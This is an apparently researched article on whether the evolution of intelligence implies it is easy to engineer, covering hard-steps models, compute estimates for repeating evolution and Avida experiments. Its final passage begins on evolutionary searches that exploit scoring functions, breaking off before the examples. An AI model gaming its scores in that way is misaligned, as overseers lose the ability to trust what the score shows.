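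The evolution of intelligence in several lineages is weaker evidence that it evolves easily if they all inherited the same lucky trait. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons, which as far as we know evolved only once. Perhaps on almost any planet where neurons evolve, they cannot support much intelligence, and ours were the exception. All the intelligent descendants of that ancestor would then have inherited the same luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved many times with very different anatomy but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. Luck in the environment could also have helped many lineages at once. For example, the extinction of the large dinosaurs opened opportunities for both mammals and birds, so their later successes were not completely independent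 trials.

Animal brains may also work on principles that do not extend to human-level thought. A chess program can beat any person at chess, but its programmers can't easily extend it to other tasks. If octopus or crow intelligence is limited in a similar way, its repeated evolution shows little about how hard human intelligence is to evolve. These animals solve a wide range of problems, which makes the comparison with a chess program seem weak, but nobody has observed one of their lineages evolve beyond that level of intelligence.

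No second species has independently reached the human level of intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought this decisive evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. He argued that only one of some 50 billion species that have lived on Earth became intelligent in the human way. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that a great many paths might lead to intelligence, so each could be very improbable while their total probability was high. Another reply is that the first species to reach this level may block the rest. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and driven many other species to extinction, possibly including the Neanderthals. If the first such species usually does this, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily. Our being alone is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is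 hard to evolve, but for the same reason the record contains no direct evidence that the last steps to the human level were easy.

### Carter's argument from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter, who pioneered self-sampling reasoning, pointed out in 1983 that the date of our arrival is also evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Human intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Intelligence therefore took close to the total time available. Carter found this coincidence strange, because the pace of evolution depends on biology and the lifetime of a star depends on nuclear physics.

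Carter compared three possibilities. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. If it typically takes about as long as a star lasts, that is an unexplained coincidence, which we should consider unlikely before seeing any evidence. If it typically takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, but the few that do must produce it before their star dies, and will often do so late. The third possibility predicts what we see, so he concluded that intelligent life is rare.

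To explain why it should take so long, he supposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson used an example about locks to show what a history containing such steps would look like. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials of ten digits each, so on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. We hear only about people who open all five in time.

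In one of Hanson's successful runs, the times, from shortest to longest, were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the easiest locks, but the other three don't show which of their locks was harder. Even a lock that normally took a million years would open after an average of 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs, because a very hard lock has almost the same tiny chance of opening in every minute of the hour. Its difficulty determines how many people succeed, but has almost no effect on when the lock opens for those who do. In the same way, we cannot tell from the fossil record whether a step normally takes ten billion years or ten trillion.

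It can, however, limit the number of hard steps. The chance that one hard step has happened by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*, and the chance that *n* of them have happened in sequence grows as *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Among planets that complete all the steps within their habitable period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is therefore

(*t* / *T*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so *t*/*T* is 4.5/5.6, or roughly 0.8. With seven hard steps, the share is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21%, the figure Hanson reached. The average time left after the last step is *T*/(*n* + 1).

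| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as the Earth | Average habitable time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 64% | 1.9 billion years |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 billion years |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 billion years |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 billion years |

If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, it happened somewhat early on Earth, but not remarkably so. If it took a hundred, only about one in five billion of the planets where intelligence evolved would have finished as early. Our ancestors therefore cannot have gone through hundreds of improbable changes by luck, and ordinary selection must have produced most of the changes that led to us. Carter first settled on one or two hard steps, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for much longer. He raised the number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*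 (2007). Other estimates range from four, which Andrew Watson found to fit best, to twelve, which David Waltham could not rule out with 95% confidence.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that each step had a constant chance of happening and that an innovation was never lost once it had evolved. But an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that carried an innovation, and evolution would have to repeat the step. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence would then be more likely to evolve on planets where the steps happened to come in quick succession, so Carter's method would underestimate the number of hard steps. They expect the error to be modest at plausible rates of disaster.

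A more serious gap is that a calculation based on dates would miss the luck of avoiding an evolutionary dead end. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear takes over every niche and usually cannot lead to high intelligence. Most planets would then never produce high intelligence, and the lucky exceptions would show no long delay in their history.

### The last six million years

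Carter's model also implies that, in successful histories, the hard steps fall at more or less random points across the available time. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, which is only about 0.13% of the Earth's history. If there were seven hard steps and the last occurred recently, the chance that any of the other six also fell within those six million years is about 0.8%. The last step could well fall there, because a civilisation may arise soon after it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that there has probably been at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, but they cannot infer that there were none.

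A single evolutionary step, if improbable enough, would defeat the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve. The forum essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how this could have happened. It divides human intelligence into an easy module, which selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, so complex that no feasible search will reliably find it. In this account, our chimpanzee-like ancestors had an early version of the easy module and a crude substitute for the hard one. The hard module then appeared by luck, and selection quickly adapted the rest of the brain to it. If so, people would have to copy the human brain to build general intelligence, because they could not expect to find the hard module again by searching.

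The scenario fits the dates, but the essay's reasons for believing in such a module are loose analogies with problems that computer scientists consider intractable. One commenter asked why the same reasoning would not also have ruled out programs for playing chess or recognising objects. Another thought that any hard step must have come earlier, because chimpanzees show self-awareness, problem solving and some understanding of other minds. Whether humans have an ability that differs in kind from those of apes is a separate question from when that ability arose.

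### Were there any hard steps?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a probability calculation. They assumed a fixed number of steps and estimated the expected time for each. In one version, the steps were the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotic cells (the complex cells of animals and plants) and the evolution of intelligence. To reflect their great initial uncertainty, they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude of waiting time from a few minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years. Under these assumptions, there was a 27% probability that a planet like the Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. When they took account of when the steps happened on Earth, this probability fell to 0.2%. The probability that the chance is below one in a trillion was then about 94%.

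The dates are good evidence against fast steps, which would have happened sooner. But we can't use them to tell slow steps from extremely slow ones, so the figure of one in a trillion depends heavily on the upper limit of 10<sup>19</sup> years for a step's expected waiting time. The authors acknowledge this. They calculate that to give even a 10% probability that planets like ours have better than a 10% chance of evolving intelligence, one would have to rule out an expected waiting time of more than about 40 billion years for any step. They think such certainty would be unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about how these steps occurred.

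Carter's argument and this calculation both assume that evolution could take each step as soon as the previous one was complete. Carter had written that it was "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), reply that people who study the Earth's history can easily think of one. For most of that history, the air contained too little oxygen.

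Mills and colleagues estimate that people cannot live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reliably reached such levels only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history. An open fire needs more oxygen, about 88% of today's level, so an industrial civilisation could not have started earlier either. Eukaryotic cells and animals need much less, but even they probably could not have lived before about 2.2 billion years ago. On this account, we arrived late because Earth became habitable for people late, and our evolution need not have been improbable.

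The other support for hard steps is that some changes seem to have happened only once. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues give several reasons why a probable event might look unique:

- Earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving evidence. Plants and algae descend from cells that took in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of them.
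- The first lineage to succeed may take all the available resources and prevent others from following. The first bacteria to release oxygen, for instance, may have outcompeted any rivals before those had perfected the chemistry.
- An innovation may destroy the conditions in which it arose. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started, and photosynthesis later removed that atmosphere.

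None of this proves that the steps were easy, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. If planets rarely get enough oxygen, intelligence is still rare, but because of geology rather than biology. That difference would matter to the argument from evolution, because engineers do not need to oxygenate a planet, so a geological accident that delayed our ancestors would not make a thinking machine any harder to design.

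Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had considered the oxygen explanation in 2021. They ran a version of their model in which the last two steps, to vertebrates on land and then to intelligence, were impossible until oxygen levels were high enough. Both steps then look quick, and fast rates become much more probable. They still found a probability of more than 60% that intelligence had less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. But much of that 60% comes from the starting assumption that waiting times could be enormous, which is also a weakness of the original calculation. Their stronger argument is that an alternative must explain why eukaryotic cells and other innovations also took so long. Mills and colleagues offer such explanations, but admit that scientists still dispute how much oxygen the first animals needed and how much was available.

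Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend hard steps differently, by suggesting why two of them, the genetic code and symbolic language, would be hard on any planet. A code is useless without something to read it, and in living cells the instructions for building the reading machinery are themselves written in the code, so the code and its reader had to evolve together. They see a similar circle in language, where a shared vocabulary helps people cooperate but can spread only if people already have a good deal of trust and cooperation.

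Prokopenko and colleagues illustrate the second circle with the Stag Hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. If they doubt one another, they all settle for hares. Animals might likewise come close to language and then drift away from it. Honeybees dance to show the direction of food that is out of sight, but they can't negate a message or put one inside another. The researchers present this as a conjecture and don't estimate how improbable either step was. They also distinguish a species' capacity for language from its chance of reaching language by natural evolution. Engineers already have languages they can give to a machine, so they don't need to solve the problem of getting the first speakers to agree on one.

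Astronomers may be able to test some of these claims. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich air, and signs of technology should be common too. Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years, which gives their planets much more time for hard steps. The model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore implies that most civilisations should arise around red dwarfs, if planets there are as habitable as the Earth. Since we orbit a different kind of star, the team predicts that red dwarf planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life.

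### How much of the premise survives

For an engineer, the relevant question is whether brains were hard to evolve once nervous systems existed, not whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life. It would not matter if the origin of life or of complex cells took extraordinary luck, because computers need neither. The evidence is best on the evolution of brains. Several lineages became clever separately, and the timing of evolution makes more than one hard step near the end unlikely.

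Two remaining possibilities would make intelligence harder to engineer. The neurons of our wormlike ancestor may have had some rare property that makes intelligence possible, or a single improbable step may separate human thought from that of apes and crows. Biologists have no evidence for either. Against the first, Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models predict the behaviour of individual neurons impressively well, though the models could still be missing something subtle. Against the second, they offer only the general point that hard steps are few. Shulman therefore thinks that, under self-sampling, the evidence should shift people's opinions moderately, and that their conclusions will still depend on their initial views.

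The "non-hard" premise is therefore reasonable but unproven for anyone who rejects self-indication, and an estimate of the computing needed to repeat evolution should allow for luck. Even if the premise is false, people might still be able to build an intelligent machine. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution to produce but relatively easy for a modern civilisation.

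## How much computing would it take to repeat evolution?

Simulating the nervous systems of all the animals that have ever lived would take very roughly 10<sup>41</sup> arithmetic operations, about 200 trillion times as many as the largest known AI training run. This figure leaves out the animals' surroundings and any luck involved in evolution, so repeating evolution could take much more computing. It could also take less, because engineers could select for intelligence directly, but nobody knows how much less.

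Researchers measure computation in FLOP, the total number of operations, and computing speed in FLOPS, the number of operations per second. They compare very large numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, because engineers with electric power do not have to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells their energy. This excludes most organisms, since there are about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar cells but only about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. They count neurons rather than animals because testing every candidate usually takes more computing than any other step in an evolutionary algorithm, and a test of intelligence probably requires simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

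Their estimate has four steps:

1. A fruit fly has about 10<sup>5</sup> neurons. If all 10<sup>19</sup> insects had as many, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons. This is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand each.
2. Other animals might add a factor of ten, which makes 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans hardly matter, because before farming there were fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> people, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.
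3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To get through a billion years in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life, which is like simulating 10<sup>34</sup> neurons at normal speed.
4. The last step is to multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on how much detail matters.

| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
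|---|---|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

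Shulman and Bostrom give a range of speeds from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10<sup>34</sup>. To get 10<sup>31</sup>, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, and their least demanding model needs at least one. The published lower end therefore seems to be mistakenly low by three orders of magnitude. Over the year, it would total 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP instead of 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>.

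The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as fast about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would make supercomputers 10<sup>15</sup> times as fast, or about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOPS. That would just reach the lower end of the published range, but it is only a thousandth of the corrected lower end.

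### Counting the operations of worms

The most widely discussed estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To forecast when people could afford to train it, Cotra used several biological yardsticks for the computation required. The largest is the Evolution Anchor, the computation done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

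Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. For the amount of computation going on at any moment, she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. There are between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> of them, and she assumes that each performs about 10,000 FLOPS, since the best-studied species has some 7,500 connections between its neurons. With 10<sup>21</sup> worms, the sum is

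10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> worms × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOPS = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

She estimates that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS, so the seven billion people alive today do nearly as much computation as all the worms. But for almost all of the period there were very few or no people, while the number of worms has probably stayed about the same. She therefore treats the average ancestor as a worm.

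This total is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but partly by luck, because the two calculations count different animals at different rates. Cotra's figure for the human brain is equivalent to 10,000 FLOPS or more per neuron. Applying this rate to 10<sup>25</sup> neurons over her 10<sup>16</sup> seconds gives 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. The rate is surely too high for insects, whose neurons have fewer connections than ours, but it shows how easily a different assumption can change the answer by an order of magnitude or more.

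### Why Cotra treats it as an upper bound

The Evolution Anchor assumes that engineers would search no more efficiently than natural selection, starting from something as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. Cotra thinks they could do better. The number of worms in nature depends on the available food and space, so natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival in the wild also depends heavily on chance, and an artificial test could measure the desired behaviour more cleanly.

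Her other reason is that existing AI programs had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used to produce these abilities. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, evolution performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second.

The Evolution Anchor is a soft upper bound. Cotra gave about a 10% probability that training a transformative system with 2020 methods would take more computation than it predicts, and said that 25% would also be defensible. She expected some efficiencies but did not lower the estimate for them, partly because she might have left out things that would raise it. For example, the predecessors of true neurons may have done relevant work, and simulating the DNA of the earliest animals might take more computation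 than simulating their few neurons.

### The missing environment

Nuño Sempere (2022) points out in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation of evolution has to include a world that supplies those stimuli. Similarly, a program that learns the board game Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. He does not know how detailed the world would have to be. The game *Minecraft* needs a computer of about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOPS, while simulating a whole planet with an atmosphere might be far beyond any supercomputer.

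Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the size of this and other corrections in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Running *Minecraft* for a billion years would add 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and running a computer used to simulate the atmosphere for that long would add about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Both are negligible beside 10<sup>41</sup>. But these figures cover one copy of a game and one coarse model of the weather, and neither could hold 10<sup>21</sup> worms with soil to crawl through and bacteria to eat. Each worm's nervous system needs only 10,000 FLOPS in Cotra's calculation, so the environment adds little only if it needs less than that per worm. If every worm's surroundings needed as much computing as one game of *Minecraft*, the total would be 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP.

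The most extreme proposal is to simulate living things molecule by molecule. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger Meandering Moose, argues that DNA is what changes in evolution, so a true upper bound has to include molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the estimate as 10<sup>10</sup> people with 10<sup>28</sup> atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, and by 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. At one operation per atom per second, that comes to 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. They call the factor of a million arbitrary and think one operation per atom is much too low, because atoms affect one another and the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms.

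Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism would help. Evolution took place in a physically accurate world, but it was not designed to produce intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and a short test might show what an animal can do without the need to simulate its whole life. They seem right that simulating molecules would not help. It is less certain that a simple world would be enough, since the search would not favor general intelligence in an environment too simple to reward it.

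### Estimates from energy

Ahuja and Schmidt describe a method the researcher Ege Erdil used that doesn't require counting animals. He started from the Landauer limit, the least energy that can erase one bit of information. The limit is proportional to temperature, and at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, it is 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules from the Sun each year, enough for 10<sup>47</sup> erasures.

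Erdil then made four reductions:

- two or three orders of magnitude because each arithmetic operation probably needs 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because physical systems do not reach the limit
- two or three because most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

He estimated 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years. The total would range from 10<sup>43</sup> with all the reductions at their largest to 10<sup>46</sup> with all of them at their smallest.

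Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy efficiency of human computation in place of the Landauer limit. They reasoned that a joule used by a human produces more computation than the average joule of sunlight falling on the Earth, much of which the air absorbs or clouds reflect. They calculated upper bounds of 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP from the brain's energy use and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP from the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

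These bounds are hard to reproduce. A brain that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS on 20 watts performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. At that efficiency, the roughly 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules the Earth takes in over a billion years would allow 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP, more than three million times the published figure. Either the spreadsheet behind the bounds makes large further reductions or it contains a mistake, so the bounds are weak evidence that Cotra's total is too high. Ahuja and Schmidt also note that a computer may need more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself uses, so the Earth's energy supply limits how much computation nature did but not how much a simulation of nature would take.

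### An allowance for luck

If human intelligence depended on improbable steps, one simulated history would probably fail to produce it. Erdil estimated that allowing for this would add at most about six orders of magnitude, which raises the range to 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. He used a model by Robin Hanson in which a civilisation that expands into space arises on about one planet in 10<sup>20</sup>, after roughly six hard steps.

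An engineer could run one simulated planet for longer instead of simulating 10<sup>20</sup> planets. Erdil used a remark by John Schulman that running many searches side by side is much less useful than running one search for longer. The chance of completing six hard steps grows as the sixth power of the time available, as long as that time is short compared with the time each step is expected to take. Running one planet about 2,000 times as long therefore raises the chance of success by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>. With only three hard steps, the search would have to run about five million times as long for the same gain, which is close to Erdil's limit of six orders of magnitude.

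Erdil also pointed out that no allowance is needed if everything that matters for general intelligence evolved within the last ten million years, because the last hard step probably came long before that. This second argument depends on Hanson's model, in which hard steps are evenly spaced on average.

### The gap to the largest training runs

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At Cotra's rate, evolution performed that much computation in 50 seconds.

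| Estimate | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 14 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, efficiency of the human brain | 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 14 |
| Cotra | 10<sup>41</sup> | 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected lower end | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 15 |
| Erdil, from energy | 10<sup>45</sup> | 18 |
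| Cotra's figure with Erdil's full allowance for luck | 10<sup>47</sup> | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 25 |
| Simulation of molecules | 10<sup>60</sup> | 33 |

Developers do not always disclose how much computation they use, so larger training runs may exist, but even one ten times as large would narrow the gap by only one order of magnitude. The newest model did not necessarily take the most computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, excluding earlier experiments.

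The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run would reach 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in about 20 years, but the growth could not continue for that long without enormous improvements in chips. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power supply of about 1.1 gigawatts, by Epoch AI's figures. At roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS per chip, the data centre would take 4.5 trillion years to perform 10<sup>41</sup> operations and would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in about 40,000 years.

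Simply repeating evolution is therefore impossible with present technology. Evolving intelligence on computers can work only if engineers find a way to do it with at least 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's estimate.

### What an engineer could save

Natural selection favours whatever helps an organism leave descendants, and greater intelligence often does not. Shulman and Bostrom note that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it has learned enough to benefit. Much of selection also acts on traits unrelated to thought, such as immune defences against parasites that keep evolving. An engineer could reward intelligence alone and set a series of gradually harder tests so that the search does not get stuck.

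They say that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and that it is hard to find any basis for choosing among these figures. Starting from 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, a saving of five orders of magnitude would leave a search about two billion times as large as the Grok 4 run, and a saving of ten would leave one 20,000 times as large. A saving of 25 would leave 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which a laptop can do in a few hours. It is hard to believe that such a small search would be enough, since researchers have run far larger ones without finding general intelligence. A saving of 25 is more plausible if the starting point is the 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP needed to simulate neurons in the most detail, because much of that detail may be unnecessary.

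It is hard to estimate how much computing a search could save by testing intelligence directly, because nobody knows how strongly selection favoured intelligence in our ancestors at each stage over hundreds of millions of years. Suppose a mutation that makes an animal slightly cleverer gives it 1% more surviving offspring on average, while luck typically changes the number by about 100%. It would take around 10,000 animals for the advantage to stand out from chance. A direct test of cleverness might need only a few, which would save three or four orders of magnitude. If the advantage were 0.01%, it would take about 100 million animals, and the saving would be seven or eight orders of magnitude.

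We also can't simply multiply the separate savings in computing. A smaller population takes less computing to simulate but produces fewer useful mutations, and a shorter test takes less computing but may miss abilities that appear only with long experience. The only sure way to measure the total saving would be to evolve general intelligence artificially and compare the computation used with nature's.

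### Where to search

Even an engineer with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP of computing would have to choose a set of designs to search. Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's work that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argues that this could make the attempt to repeat evolution fail. Evolution seems to have searched a much larger space of brain designs than the AI methods of 2020 covered, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Signals in brains travel both forwards and backwards through a complicated network, the rules for how activity changes from moment to moment are more complex than in artificial networks, and the network changes during an animal's life.

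The space of designs that engineers choose to search may be too small to contain a generally intelligent one or, if they include everything that might matter, too large to search. Lin suggests that one could set an upper bound by defining a space that certainly includes the human brain and calculating how much computing it would take to test every design in it, but nobody knows how to define such a space. She worries less about building a virtual world, since existing technology could probably supply one, although running it might take a large share of the computing.

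By Cotra's own estimates, the computing required depends heavily on the space being searched. Evolution searched among genomes, which direct the growth of brains. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far less than a description of every connection in a brain. She estimated that searching a space this compact with AI training methods would take about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude less than the Evolution Anchor. But she doubted that researchers could soon find a suitable encoding. They would have to learn how genes direct the growth of a brain, or invent something equally good.

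Lin's objection means that 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is an upper bound only for someone who already has a suitable space of designs, but it does not show that such a space is especially hard to find. Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the neural networks of 2020 would be enough if researchers made them much larger and trained them for longer, partly because the same simple training method had already produced many useful abilities, including language.

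### Whether biological totals predict anything

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the entire approach. He argues that people who understood intelligence well would need much less computing to build an intelligent machine than people who understood it poorly. A forecast therefore requires knowing the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge, and the amount of computing needed at each level of knowledge. We can measure the first, but we know almost nothing about the third.

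Hans Moravec's forecast of human-level AI is a cautionary example. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated from studies of the retina that the human brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008 without producing human-level AI.

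Yudkowsky is also confident that a machine could think as well as a person with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps in succession. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the energy that physics requires for its computation.

These points concern the computing needed to run a mind, while 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is an estimate of the computing needed to find one. An efficient design could still take a great deal of computing to discover. But his main argument applies to both, because knowledge can shorten a search at least as much as it can improve a design.

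The objection is stronger against a forecast than against an upper bound. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for setting limits. If a search with no understanding succeeded with a certain amount of computing, people with some understanding should be able to succeed with less. As described above, this inference requires a suitable environment, a suitable space of designs, and an allowance for luck.

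Later events partly support both sides. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s and now seems about twenty years too late. She predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing fairly well. But she expected AI methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year instead. Most of her error therefore came from the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had called hard to measure. However, Alexander finds that progress up to 2026 came mainly from more computing and steady improvements, without the sudden change of method that Yudkowsky had thought likely. The evolutionary total contributed little to the error. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%, and Alexander reports that her forecast barely changes when using only the yardstick based on a single human brain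 planning over hours or days.

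## What have artificial evolution and automated search produced?

Artificial evolution and related kinds of automated search have produced logic programs, learning algorithms, mathematical discoveries and better software, but blind variation has not come close to producing general intelligence on a computer. The experiments are still a useful test of the argument from evolution, because researchers can repeat them with one condition changed and list what people supplied and what the search had to find. In the most productive recent systems, people supply a great deal, including a language model that generates the changes to test.

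### Digital organisms

Avida is a computer world of "digital organisms", short programs that copy their own code with random errors and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave organisms extra processing time for performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest function, EQU, takes two strings and outputs a 1 where they match and a 0 where they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions. Avida has 26 kinds of instruction, so about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> sequences of that length are possible.

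Every population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor, which had 15 instructions for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. The researchers varied only which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

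The populations in the last row tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, against 12.2 million where all the functions earned rewards, so too few trials cannot explain why they never evolved EQU. Together they tested about a billion genomes. No particular simpler function was necessary, because EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments where one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward.

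Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared after 111 steps, in a genome of 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed it. Simpler functions depended on 22 of the same 35. The mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Avida is much better evidence than Dawkins's weasel program, in which each letter counts independently, because selection in Avida built a function whose parts depended on one another, even though some of the steps lowered fitness.

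A critic could say that the researchers "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler useful ones. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires this. This is a fair defence of biology, but an engineer who wants to evolve intelligence has to find a similar series of useful intermediate abilities and reward them. The rewards were also far larger than the advantages usually found in nature. They ranged from a factor of 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU, and they multiplied, so an organism that performed all nine functions gained energy about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

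### Search finds what the score rewards

Engineers who use evolutionary algorithms usually write a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. The scores often reward something other than what the engineer wanted. Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), collected 32 surprising results from researchers who had seen them happen. Several came from a score or test that did not measure what the researcher intended:

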